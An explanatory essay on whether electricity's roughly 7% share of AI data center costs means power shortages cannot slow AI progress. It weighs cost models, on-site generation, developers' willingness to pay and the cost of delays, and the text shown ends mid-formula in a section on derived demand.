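# Electricity's Small Share of AI Compute Costs and What It Implies for AI Takeoff

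## What is the argument that electricity is too cheap to slow AI down?

Companies train and run modern AI systems in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips. The largest data centers need about as much electricity as a city, but electricity is only roughly a tenth of their cost because the chips are so expensive. Many analysts infer that AI companies will pay whatever power costs, so power will not hold AI back. Others think electricity is already the main constraint. The two groups mostly agree about prices but disagree about whether spending more can get power plants and grid connections working soon enough. The answer affects how fast AI could improve if it began to automate its own research.

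Elon Musk responded to this argument in the interview *Elon Musk* on 5 February 2026. He wants to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels can face the sun around the clock. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that energy makes up only 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data center. Most of the rest goes on chips, which a company that moved to orbit would still have to buy, with no technician on hand to replace the ones that fail. The move would therefore save on only a small part of the cost. "The availability of energy is the issue," Musk replied. By his account, chip production was growing almost exponentially while electricity production outside China was nearly flat, so the chips would have nothing to run on.

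John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe and co-host that day, suggested bypassing the utilities by building private power plants beside the data centers, as Musk's AI company, xAI, had done for its Colossus 2 site. Musk asked, "where do you get the power plants from?" He said the makers of gas turbines had sold out through 2030. For much of the exchange, the hosts proposed things that money could buy, and Musk responded by naming what would have to exist first.

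Musk used that answer to support his plan to put AI in orbit. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports his forecast that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. He has a stake in people believing this, since his company SpaceX would do the launching. But someone could reject the forecast entirely and still agree with him that electricity's small share of costs doesn't answer the worry about whether enough electricity will be available.

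### Power, energy and the cost of compute

These chips, called accelerators, are built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Developers use them for training, in which a model learns patterns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model responds to requests. "Compute" usually means the capacity to do these calculations.

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a 1 GW facility running at full power for a year uses 8.76 million MWh. The distinction matters here because developers mostly pay for electricity by the megawatt-hour, but they need a certain number of megawatts at a particular site from a particular date. A data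 center without a grid connection can't use cheap energy from elsewhere on the grid.

Figures in gigawatts also vary in what they cover. IT capacity is the power that the computing equipment can draw, before cooling and conversion losses. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, adds 20–30% to IT capacity to get the power that has to reach the site (*Dylan Patel*, March 2026 interview). Musk's estimate covers even more, including cooling for the hottest hour of the year and spare generators to cover maintenance. He arrived at roughly 1 GW of generating capacity for 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, or about 3 kilowatts each.

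The research institute Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Its researchers multiplied the number of each kind of chip by its maximum rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. Because the estimate is based on chips sold rather than measured electricity use, it includes any chips sitting in warehouses for lack of a grid connection. It is a good guide to the size of the industry, but it can't show whether Musk is right about unpowered chips.

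Individual sites are growing quickly too. The IT capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to a September 2026 analysis by Axel Campos and Ben Cottier in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, compares that with the peak load of 313,000 typical American family homes.

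Total cost of ownership is the yearly cost of a data center, with purchases spread over their useful lives and running costs added. Dylan Patel's firm calculates it from the costs of chips, servers, networking, the building, staff, spare parts and credit. For an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, it comes to about $1.40 per hour over five years. Electricity's cost share is the fraction of such a total spent on electricity, and it changes with the prices of chips and power.

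Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that would take. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, described a fast version in which hundreds of millions of human-level AIs automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a single year. Each copy would need accelerators to run on, and more for its experiments. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that AI companies already use many times as much compute on trials and dead ends as on the final training of a model. A cap on electricity would therefore limit how many AIs could do research and how many ideas they could test, though better software could ease both limits by letting them do more with the same hardware.

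### The argument step by step

People who make the argument usually do so in a sentence or two, which makes it easy to miss how many separate claims it contains. Spelled out, there are five:

1. Electricity is a small share of the cost of AI compute.
2. So even a large rise in the price of electricity barely raises the cost of compute.
3. So developers will pay the higher price.
4. Higher payments bring forth enough power in time.
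5. So electricity will not slow AI.

The first three are about price. If electricity makes up a share *s* of total cost, and its price rises to *k* times the old level while other costs stay the same, total cost rises by a fraction *s* × (*k* − 1), so a small share means a small increase. With a share of 10%, doubling the power price adds 10% to the cost of compute and tripling it adds 20%. Dylan Patel's example comes out a little lower. He said that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an hour of H100 time from $1.40 to about $1.50.

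Whether developers would pay the extra depends on what compute is worth to them. Dylan Patel thinks ten cents is trivial beside the value of what the models now produce. xAI did pay extra when it faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis. It rented portable gas generators, which cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant on the grid. The example comes from McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025), in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Their example supports the argument, but they reject its conclusion because they regard power as the main obstacle to American AI.

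The small size of the electricity bill does not show that paying more will bring forth enough power in time. If a developer offers three times the going rate for a gas turbine that another customer has on order, it may well get the turbine and open its data center sooner. But the world has the same number of turbines, and the other customer now has to wait. If that customer is a rival AI company, AI as a whole has gained nothing. The offer helps AI in aggregate only if it draws equipment or power away from other uses, or if it induces manufacturers to make more than they otherwise would. Making more takes as long as it takes to expand a factory.

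Premise 4 may still be true. High prices generally increase supply, and people who expect that to happen here have specific reasons. But premise 4 needs its own evidence about turbines, permits and queues, because even proof of premises 1 to 3 would not help establish it.

Taken literally, "electricity will not slow AI" is a stronger claim than the argument's better defenders make. Anson Ho and three colleagues, who set out the fullest version in Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), conclude that power shortages will probably add months, though not years, to construction times. Their forecast is about data centers in the United States up to 2030, not about takeoff. A delay of a few months is minor in a five-year building program, but it would be a large part of the single year in which Aschenbrenner imagines a decade of progress.

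### Who accepts it and who doesn't

Ho and colleagues endorse the price argument. They write that chips in the most advanced data centers cost roughly ten times as much as power, so companies willing to buy the chips will pay extra for electricity. To their credit, they also argue for premise 4, and most of their essay is about where the power would come from: more gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, and deals in which data centers cut their consumption during the few hours when the grid is most strained. Ostrovsky, in Epoch AI's general guide of July 2026, is much briefer. He reasons that operators prepared to pay for chips will "probably" be able to pay for power, and his only evidence on timing is a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days.

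Dylan Patel is, if anything, more confident. He lists ship engines, fuel cells and converted aircraft engines among the things that could generate power for data centers, and he expects suppliers to deliver in time, partly because their supply chains are much simpler than those for chips. This points to a second argument, which is easy to confuse with the one about price. If the world cannot make accelerators fast enough, electricity will not be what slows AI, even if it is expensive. Dwarkesh Patel leaned the same way in his published notes on the Musk interview. He reasoned that AI would need orbital power only if chipmakers expanded enormously while every method of generating electricity on Earth failed to keep up, which he thought unlikely because chips are so much harder to make. If he is right, statement 5 could turn out true without anyone having tested premise 4.

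On the other side, Musk takes the most extreme view. He told Dwarkesh Patel that power is the limit until AI moves to space and that chips are the limit afterwards, and he guessed that towards the end of 2026 companies would begin to pile up chips they could not switch on. In their CSIS study, McGeady and colleagues make the narrower claim that electricity supply is the "most acutely binding constraint" on expanding American compute, meaning that its shortage limits output and more of any other input adds nothing. They write that the time it takes to get power to a site matters far more to developers than the price of power, and more even than access to advanced chips. OpenAI funded the study and would benefit from the faster permitting it recommends, which is a reason to look for other support before relying on its ranking of constraints. The study's demand forecast, more than 80 GW of American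 data center capacity by 2030, comes from Dylan Patel's firm, so he and the think tank are unlikely to disagree about how much power developers want.

Aschenbrenner is the hardest to classify. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he wrote that power, rather than willingness to spend, had become the binding constraint on the largest planned training sites. In effect, he accepted premises 1 to 3 but found that they were not enough to remove the constraint. He also thought, however, that American natural gas could supply even a 100 GW site, and he called the barriers "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments, permitting and utility regulation. On his view, premise 4 holds if governments and companies choose to remove those barriers. McGeady and colleagues are close to this position, since they describe the engineering as not difficult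 and put the burden on policymakers.

Reporting from later in 2026 has not settled the disagreement. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported figures from the insurance broker Howden that show data center power demand growing 19% a year and the grid growing 2%. Data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, so 19% growth in their demand adds less than 1% to the national total, which makes the contrast less alarming than it looks. But national totals can also understate the problem, because a data center has to get its power in one place. Gillett thinks the United States has the electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it where they need it. If so, "availability" covers at least two problems, a shortage of power plants and a shortage of wires and connections. A company that builds its own gas plant avoids only the second.

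Both sides of the argument cite the xAI plants. Ho and colleagues cite them as proof that a determined company can get power fast, while McGeady and colleagues cite the rented generators in Memphis to show how far a company will go to avoid waiting for the grid. Musk, who was in charge of the work, remembers a series of "miracles", including a move across the state line to Mississippi after permit trouble in Tennessee. All three accounts may well be accurate. They show that one early buyer who was willing to overpay could get power ahead of others. The case is weaker evidence about whether the whole industry can do this at once, since every idle generator that xAI rented was one fewer for other companies.

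## How large is electricity's share of the cost of AI compute?

People usually put electricity at about a tenth of the cost of AI compute. Published figures range from roughly 5% to 25%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count as electricity cost and as total cost. Epoch AI published a cost model in 2026 that lists its inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation. It describes a hypothetical data center with 1 GW of IT capacity, owned by an American hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Microsoft or Google) and powered entirely from the grid. The data center uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, racks in which 72 accelerators work as one machine. It costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the annualized cost of the chips and building, and electricity accounts for about 7% of that.

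### The electricity bill

The computing equipment can draw 1,000 MW, and cooling and conversion losses add an average of 14% over the year, for a total of 1,140 MW. The equipment rarely runs at full capacity, so Epoch AI assumes average use of 71%, which lowers the average draw to about 809 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 7.1 million MWh, or 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh). Epoch AI prices this electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the average 2024 industrial price across states, weighted by each state's number of data center projects. The annual bill is therefore about $590 million, or 7% of the $8.5 billion.

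The 71% is an average of four estimates. If the same equipment ran at full load all year instead, the electricity bill would rise to about $830 million and electricity's share of the cost to 9.5%.

The 14% for cooling and losses is a yearly average too. For a site at peak operation, Epoch AI uses 40%, based on figures from the Uptime Institute and SemiAnalysis. So a data center that pays for an average of 809 MW needs about 1,400 MW at peak. The cost share reflects only the average, but the developer needs a grid connection or power plant big enough for the peak.

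### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

A company pays for electricity every year but buys its chips all at once. To compare the two, Epoch AI converts the chips' purchase price into an equal yearly cost, like the payment on a fixed-rate mortgage. It multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the owner would have to earn back each year to recover the money plus a return. If *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the number of years the equipment lasts, the factor is *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ).

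Epoch AI converts upfront costs to annual costs by multiplying by 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the cost of one GB200 rack at about $3.9 million, including networking and storage. At 0.24, that becomes $936,000 a year. Spreading the price evenly over five years would give $780,000 a year, and the additional $156,000 is the cost of having the money tied up. The same $3.9 million spent on a building would cost only $507,000 a year, because the building lasts much longer.

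Different combinations of chip lifespan and return produce a factor of 0.24, such as five years at about 6.4% or six years at about 11.5%. Someone who disagrees with the factor could therefore be disagreeing about how long chips last or about what investors expect to earn.

### How much the answer moves

Chip life is the most debatable input. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel recounts that the investor Michael Burry has argued for three years or less. Patel's firm assumes five, and he thinks chips could stay useful for longer because better models let an old chip do more valuable work. The table below includes Epoch AI's totals for chip lives of three and seven years. The other rows change only the price of electricity or servers. They are based on servers making up 60% of the total, the figure that *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat*, a 2026 essay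 from the technology research firm theCUBE Research, gives for Epoch AI's model.

| Change to the model | Total yearly cost | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Chips last three years | about $13 billion | 4.5% |
| Chips last seven years | about $7 billion | 8.4% |
| Electricity price doubles | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Electricity price triples | $9.7 billion | 18% |
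| Servers cost half as much | $6.0 billion | 10% |
| Servers cost half as much and electricity price doubles | $6.5 billion | 18% |
| Servers are free | $3.4 billion | 17% |

A shorter chip life lowers electricity's share of the cost, because the owner has to recover the price of the chips in fewer years while the annual power bill stays the same. If, as some people think, the AI industry is understating how fast its chips wear out or become obsolete, electricity's share is below 5%.

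Electricity's share of the total cost changes much only if the price of electricity changes a lot. Even doubling the price wouldn't quite double the share, because the total would rise too. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated hour by hour which power plants American wholesale markets would run, and estimated that data centers had already raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average. They also found that prices could rise dramatically by 2028 if developers build what they have proposed and use it heavily. Fortune (2026) reported a study in *Environmental Research Letters* that projected increases of 6–29% by the end of the decade. If the price a data center pays rose by the full 29%, its total cost would rise by 2%, and electricity's share would go from 7% to just under 9%. This overstates the effect, because wholesale power is only part of the bill.

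Some regional prices have changed much more sharply. PJM, the largest American grid operator, holds auctions that pay power plants to promise to be available at times of peak demand. According to theCUBE Research, the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $333.44 for 2027/28. For a site that needs 1,400 MW at its peak, that would raise the yearly charge from about $15 million to $170 million. For the data center in Epoch AI's model, the increase adds less than 2% to total cost.

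Uncertainty about chip prices has only a modest effect on electricity's share. Patel and Nishball estimated that a hyperscaler pays $3.1 million for a GB200 rack before networking and storage, while ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, a comparison of data center costs in the two countries, uses $2.6 million. Cutting Epoch AI's server costs by the same proportion raises electricity's share to 7.7%. Epoch AI based its model on an earlier one by Amelia Michael, which put the cost of a 100 MW building with H100 systems at $10.8 million per megawatt per year, compared with $8.5 million in Epoch AI's model. At the higher cost and with the same power bill, electricity's share would be about 5.5%.

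### Why published figures disagree

Several independent calculations give shares close to Epoch AI's. In Dylan Patel's interview, he gives an H100 example in which doubling the price of power adds ten cents to a cost of $1.40, which implies a share of 7%. He also says in the interview that energy is 10–15% of the cost of a cluster. He doesn't explain the difference, but the higher range may include more than the electricity bill or assume more expensive power. The H100 example is easier to check.

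In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a ten-to-one ratio between chip and power costs. If chips and electricity were a data center's only costs, electricity would account for one-eleventh of the total, or about 9%, rather than 10%. Building and networking costs reduce that share further.

ChinaTalk's American example is a 400 MW data center that runs for three years at 60% utilization. Electricity costs just under $600 million at 9 cents per kWh, compared with $4 billion for construction and $5.6 billion for hardware, so it makes up between 5% and 6% of the total. But this calculation counts the full cost of construction against the first three years. If the building lasted 15 years and only a fifth of its cost were counted, electricity's share would be about 8%. In China, where ChinaTalk's comparison puts electricity at 6 cents per kWh, the same data center's power would cost over $200 million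 less, a saving of about 2% of the American data center's total cost. A Chinese operator saves far more than that on construction.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay by Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, also gives a figure of 7%. It matches Epoch AI's figure only by coincidence, because it measures the cost of building power generation as a share of the cost of building a data center, not a yearly electricity bill. Patel and Romeo say that paying twice as much to get gas turbines sooner would raise generation's share to 14% (strictly 13%, because the total also rises). These shares leave out fuel. They also compare a power plant that lasts decades with chips that Patel and Romeo expect to be worthless after three years, which makes the plant look more expensive than it would on a yearly basis.

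On-site power raises electricity's share by an amount that depends on the equipment. theCUBE Research cites a Rabobank estimate that gas power generated at the site costs about $101–107 per MWh in its fifth year, compared with $86 from the grid. At those prices, electricity would be 8% to 9% of the total in Epoch AI's model. Faster or less efficient equipment can cost more. In Dylan Patel's interview, the host puts an efficient combined-cycle gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel says the alternatives can cost as much as $3,500. For the 1,400 MW that our site needs at its peak, the expensive option would cost $4.9 billion. Using Epoch AI's factor for buildings, that is about $640 million a year before fuel, which is more than the entire grid bill. Shares above 10% are therefore quite plausible for a developer in a hurry. Adding the cost of the plant to a price per megawatt-hour such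 as Rabobank's would count the plant twice, since that price already covers it.

theCUBE Research also says on-site generation adds 5–17% to the capital cost of a project. Here it helps to check what the project includes. The lower construction figure that it uses is $17.6 million per megawatt, but the Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the chips alone at about $30 million per megawatt. The 17% must be a share of a data center without most of its chips.

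Older figures for ordinary data centers can be higher for a related reason. SemiAnalysis pointed out that hosting (the building, cooling and power) is a large part of the cost of conventional servers but only a minor part for servers full of accelerators, because the accelerators are so expensive. A figure from before the AI boom, or one that averages all data centers together, is therefore a poor estimate for a building full of GB200s.

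Electricity's share is lower still for the many AI developers who rent their data centers, because the rent includes the owner's profit. Dylan Patel's interview gives a rental price of $10–13 billion per gigawatt per year, and Epoch AI's figure for the electricity bill is 4.5–6% of that.

The economist John Quiggin's *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026) estimates OpenAI's electricity consumption from its accounts, which showed about $8 billion spent on serving customers in 2025. Quiggin assumed that 25% of this went on electricity at 10 cents per kWh, which gives 20 TWh. One reader objected that electricity should be well over half, since he couldn't see what else the money would buy. Quiggin correctly replied that the other big cost was Nvidia's chips, followed by the data centers themselves, but 25% still looks much too high. In Epoch AI's model, $8 billion of yearly cost corresponds to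 less than 7 TWh, and the rental prices Patel quotes imply even less. The 25% is an assumption for converting dollars into energy, and nobody should cite it as a measurement of electricity's share. A lower share would strengthen Quiggin's argument that current AI uses rather little electricity.

### When electricity is a third of the cost

theCUBE Research calls the 7% figure "a trap". Its main objection is that the price of the chips swamps everything else. Once the company has paid for them, electricity becomes one of its largest continuing expenses. The essay cites a model by David Leitch of ITK Research for a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s, in which electricity is about 9% of total cost over four years but about 32% of cash operating cost, meaning what the owner spends each year to keep the place running. At high utilization in a very large facility, Leitch's estimate rises to 59–85%, depending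 on the local price of power.

Electricity is 9% of the four-year total and 32% of cash operating costs, which implies that cash operating costs are a bit over a quarter of the total. Which share to use depends on what the owner can still change. An owner who already has the chips can't recover the purchase price by switching them off, so the decision to run them tonight, or to keep an old cluster going for another year, should depend on whether they would bring in more money than they cost to run. A finance department worried about next year's budget should also look at cash costs, because the price of electricity may still change after the chips have been bought.

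Electricity prices can matter a great deal when companies choose where to build, even though chips cost more. theCUBE Research calculates that a GB200 rack running at full load would use about $116,000 of electricity a year at Finnish industrial prices and $397,000 at Irish ones, though a large buyer could negotiate a lower price than the published Irish one. The chips cost about $780,000 a year in either country, so they don't affect the choice, and the annual difference of $281,000 per rack in electricity costs is a good reason to prefer Finland. A company with no alternative may still be willing to build at the more expensive site.

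Electricity's share of total cost, rather than its larger share of cash costs, is the right figure for judging whether expensive electricity would stop companies from adding compute, because a company deciding whether to build a new data center hasn't bought the chips yet. The cash figure becomes more relevant as chips age. If companies keep accelerators running for seven or ten years, a growing part of the world's AI compute will run on hardware that is already paid off.

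### What would raise the share

Electricity's share of the cost depends mainly on how much the hardware costs per watt it uses. The share stays the same if cost and power use rise in proportion, as they roughly did between Nvidia's H100 and GB200. Patel and Nishball's figures work out at about $31,000 of equipment per H100 and $54,000 per GB200, including networking and storage. The H100 draws 700 watts and the GB200 draws 1,200, so both come to about $45 per watt of chip power. The GB200 does far more work with each unit of electricity, which makes compute cheaper but doesn't reduce electricity's share of the cost.

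Electricity's share of the cost seems slightly lower for the next generation of hardware. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared early results from Nvidia's Rubin systems with the 2025 performance of GB200 systems. At one response speed, Rubin produced about ten times as much output per megawatt but only about eight times as much per dollar. A megawatt of Rubin must therefore cost around a quarter more to own. The results come from a preproduction machine running one older model, but the difference in cost per megawatt depends on estimated cost and power, not on how fast that model ran.

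Dylan Patel thinks electricity could reach 30% of the cost of a cluster, perhaps around 2035, once chipmakers have caught up with demand, developers use more custom chips and Nvidia no longer earns margins above 70%. Much of what a company now pays for an Nvidia accelerator is profit for Nvidia, and a developer that designs its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, can avoid some of it. Patel is surely right about the direction, because if accelerators became cheaper without using less power, electricity would be a larger part of the total cost.

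But if electricity starts at 10–15% of the total, as he says, and its price stays the same, all other costs combined would have to fall by roughly 60–75% for its share to reach 30%. In Epoch AI's model, electricity would be only 17% of the total even if servers were free, because buildings, networking and other expenses would remain. If servers cost half as much as they do now, the price of electricity would have to nearly quadruple for its share to reach 30%. Longer chip lives would also raise electricity's share, as would higher utilization, which increases the power bill without requiring the company to buy anything else.

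Patel's scenario also depends on accelerators becoming plentiful. While they are scarce, their makers can keep charging high prices, which is partly why electricity is such a small share of the cost of compute.

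## How much could developers pay for power before compute stopped being worth it?

Although electricity is only 7% of the total cost, a large enough increase in its price would still raise developers' costs substantially. If electricity's share of total cost is *s*, multiplying its price by *m* multiplies the total by 1 + *s*(*m* − 1).

For the 1 GW data center in Epoch AI's model, tripling the price of power adds 14% to the cost of compute. Raising the price tenfold adds 63%. The yearly cost then goes from $8.5 billion to almost $13.9 billion, and electricity makes up 43% of it. That increase is slightly larger than the one from chips lasting only three years, which would raise Epoch AI's total to about $13 billion. Investors argue about how long chips last because a change of that size can decide whether a data center makes money.

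Dylan Patel considered a much smaller increase in his H100 example, where doubling the price of power adds ten cents to an hourly cost of $1.40. He was defending paying up to $3,500 per kilowatt for generators instead of $1,500, which he said would add only "a few cents per hour" to the cost of a GPU.

The arithmetic supports him. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) allows about 1.3 kilowatts of supply for each H100, including its share of the server and the cooling. An extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds about $2,600 per H100. At the yearly rate Epoch AI uses for buildings, that is 4 cents an hour. If the generators had to pay for themselves as quickly as the chips do, it would be 7 cents.

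How much more an owner can pay for electricity depends on the chip's rent. Patel knows of AI labs that have signed two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. At that rent, the owner earns a dollar more than the hourly cost of $1.40. Electricity makes up about ten cents of that cost, so its price could rise elevenfold before the owner lost money. At a rent of $2 it could rise sevenfold, and at $1.40 any increase would cause a loss.

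### Before and after buying the chips

A company planning a data center needs to expect enough revenue to cover all its costs, including the chips. Suppose that at today's power price, it expects revenue to exceed total cost by a fraction *g*, and electricity makes up a fraction *s* of that cost. The most it can pay for power is then 1 + *g*/*s* times today's price. If electricity's share is 7%, a margin of 7% over total cost lets the company pay double, and 14% lets it pay triple. If the project would only break even, *g* is zero and the company can't pay more than today's price, however small electricity's share is.

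Compute rents give some idea of how much developers could pay for power. At the rents of $10–13 billion per gigawatt per year mentioned in Patel's interview, the data center in Epoch AI's model could pay between $295 and $720 per MWh and still recover its costs, or 3.5 to 8.6 times the $83 that the model assumes. A power price ten times the model's would stop construction even at the highest of those rents, unless the developer expected the compute to be worth more than its market rent.

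Once the chips are in place, the decision changes because only the running costs still matter. A finished site that earns $8.5 billion a year, just enough to break even at the assumed power price, uses 7.1 million MWh a year. Its revenue would cover its power bill until the price reached nearly $1,200 per MWh, about 14 times the assumed price. The true limit is a little lower, because shutting down would also save on staff, repairs and water.

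The two ceilings are far apart. At $500 per MWh, owners would keep all their break-even sites running, but nobody would plan another like them. As power prices rose, developers would therefore stop adding AI compute long before they shut much of it down.

H100 rental prices give a rough check on the higher ceiling. In the training workloads that Newkirk and colleagues model, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 0.9 kilowatts on average, or about 1 kilowatt with cooling, so each hour of use takes roughly 1 kWh. At a rent of $2.40 an hour, the owner would keep the chip running until power cost about $2,400 per MWh. Patel also describes a pessimistic case in which much better chips push the H100's rent down to 70 cents an hour. The owner would then switch it off at about $700 per MWh, so if power became very expensive, owners would shut down old chips first.

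Both ceilings rise if AI becomes more useful. In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel imagined an H100 that could do the work of a human knowledge worker and produce something like six figures of value a year. Spread over every hour of the year, $100,000 is about $11 an hour. After paying for everything else, the H100's owner could afford about $10 per kWh, or 120 times the price in Epoch AI's model. This is a thought experiment, and Dylan Patel pointed out that competition between labs stops any of them from keeping all the value their models create. If customers get most of it through lower prices, developers can't spend it on electricity.

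### What it is worth to avoid a delay

Developers can usually get expensive power sooner than cheap power. Tripling the price for a year would cost the 1 GW site about $1.2 billion. Its other costs are $7.9 billion a year, or about $150 million a week, so the extra power cost equals roughly eight weeks of other costs. If the chips are already in the building and grid power is more than about eight weeks away, the owner should take a year of triple-priced power. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the AI buildout also ranks lead times first among a developer's priorities, construction costs other than chips second, and electricity bills last.

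Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a much larger figure for the cost of delay in a keynote in Berlin on 21 October 2026. *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product* (Kerravala, 2026) reports his estimate that a 1 GW site costs about $50 billion and should bring in about $40 billion a year, so each quarter of delay loses about $10 billion of revenue. Huang sells the chips, and that day he was also launching a set of pre-wired containers whose main attraction is speed. Nvidia says they can cut installation from six months to as little as 14 days.

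China Securities Journal's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026) explains that the delay Huang meant was the time delivered hardware sits idle while workers connect and test it, rather than time spent waiting for power, and that the 14 days assume the site already has electricity and cooling. Less than three weeks later, the Xinhua reporter Liu (2026) repeated the $10 billion figure in an article about power shortages, *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*. Using the arithmetic this way is fair because an idle chip earns nothing whatever the reason, but the $40 billion behind it needs checking.

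*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Huang's figure with what data center builders have disclosed. The figure matches the price of deals that last three to six months, but contracts for five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half as much. Dylan Patel's figures for Anthropic are also well below Huang's. In March 2026 he estimated that the company would need another 4 GW to serve $60 billion of additional revenue, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Newkirk and colleagues use an index of rental prices to value an H100 at $2.40 an hour, which works out to about $20 billion a year per gigawatt of IT capacity if every chip is always rented.

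| Basis for the estimate | Yearly revenue per GW | Revenue lost in a quarter | Years of triple-priced power for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest long contracts (Cape Fear Advisors) | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | 2 |
| Anthropic's expected revenue (Patel) | $15 billion | $3.8 billion | 3 |
| H100 rental index (Newkirk and colleagues) | $20 billion | $5 billion | 4 |
| Huang's estimate (Kerravala) | $40 billion | $10 billion | 8.5 |

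Lost revenue overstates the owner's loss, because a data center that opens three months late may also close three months late and still earn most of the revenue. In that case the loss is the return investors could have earned on $50 billion of idle capital, or $1.25 billion a quarter at 10% a year. The real loss is probably larger. Patel argues that chips are worth most in their first six months, a tenth of a five-year life, because compute is scarcer now than it will be later. But even $1.25 billion is slightly more than the cost of paying triple for power for a year.

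A developer that expects the delay can avoid much of this cost by ordering the chips later. Jensen Huang puts land, power and the building at roughly $15–17 billion of a $50–60 billion site in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. If only that part stands idle, a quarter's delay costs about $400 million at the same 10%, which would pay for four months of triple-priced power. The developer also loses the profit the site would have made, but that is small if the site barely breaks even. So the companies with the strongest reason to overpay for early power are those that have already bought their chips and those that expect unusually large profits from them.

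Contracts can also shift the cost of delay from one company to another. Liu reports that Oracle sent a warning to the developer of a large New Mexico data center in September 2026, after regulators blocked permits for the gas pipeline that would supply it. If the site isn't running on schedule in 2028, Oracle will put off its payments. That gives the developer more reason than Oracle to pay extra for another source of power.

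### Counting the wait as part of the price

Newkirk and colleagues expressed the value of getting power sooner as a price per kilowatt-hour. They simulated a data center with 100,000 H100s at each of more than 4,000 locations across the United States, comparing a grid connection with an off-grid gas plant and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. They assumed that the solar systems would take two years to build, the gas plant about four, and the grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. They added $2.40 to each option's lifetime cost for every hour that an accelerator waited for power, then divided the total by the electricity delivered, discounting both at 7% a year.

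The grid was usually the cheapest option before the charge for waiting was included. Adding that charge made the better of the two solar systems cheapest in 85% of locations. This system distributes direct current, which solar panels produce and chips use, so it avoids the cost and losses of converting to alternating current and back. In West Texas its electricity costs 27 cents per kWh, more than three times the price in Epoch AI's model, and the developer pays that over the life of the system rather than for a single year. If gas plants could be ready in three years, solar would still be cheapest in 55% of locations, and gas in 35%.

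This is the most careful calculation of what speed is worth to AI developers, but it depends heavily on the $2.40 rent. Newkirk and colleagues charge the full rent for every hour of waiting, as if the developer already had the chips and could do nothing else with them. A company facing a five-year queue would order its chips much later. They also hold the rent at $2.40, although five-year-old H100s may earn far less. On the other hand, they leave out the cost of upgrading the grid for such large customers, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

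They also calculated that, in the median location, an hour on an H100 would have to be worth $1.61 for a developer to prefer the solar system to the grid. That is below the $2.40 rent but above the $1.40 that Dylan Patel's firm calculates as the cost of owning the chip. A developer in a typical location whose compute was worth only the cost of owning it should therefore wait for the grid.

Even with a ceiling of $2.40, the last few hours of electricity aren't worth buying for an off-grid solar site, which needs many more panels and batteries to get through its cloudiest weeks. According to the study, raising the share of hours with full power from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing, which covers the additional cost in every climate zone except the one represented by Seattle. Going from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about a tenth as much, and compute alone didn't justify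 the expense in any zone.

### Would developers use less electricity?

The calculations so far assume that a unit of compute always needs the same amount of electricity. If it doesn't, developers could respond to higher prices by using less power without giving up compute. Economists would call developers' demand for electricity a derived demand, because developers want electricity only to produce something else. Marshall used the example of plasterers in *Principles of Economics* (1890). People hire plasterers because they want houses, and plasterers' wages are a small part of the cost of a house, so a large raise barely changes that cost and builders keep hiring them. The argument that developers will pay whatever power costs applies the same reasoning to electricity.

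John Hicks found in 1932 that a small share of costs doesn't always have this effect. In a simple version of his formula, which assumes that the other inputs are available at a constant price, a 1% rise in the price of electricity reduces the amount that developers buy by about

*s*η + (1 − *s*)σ percent.

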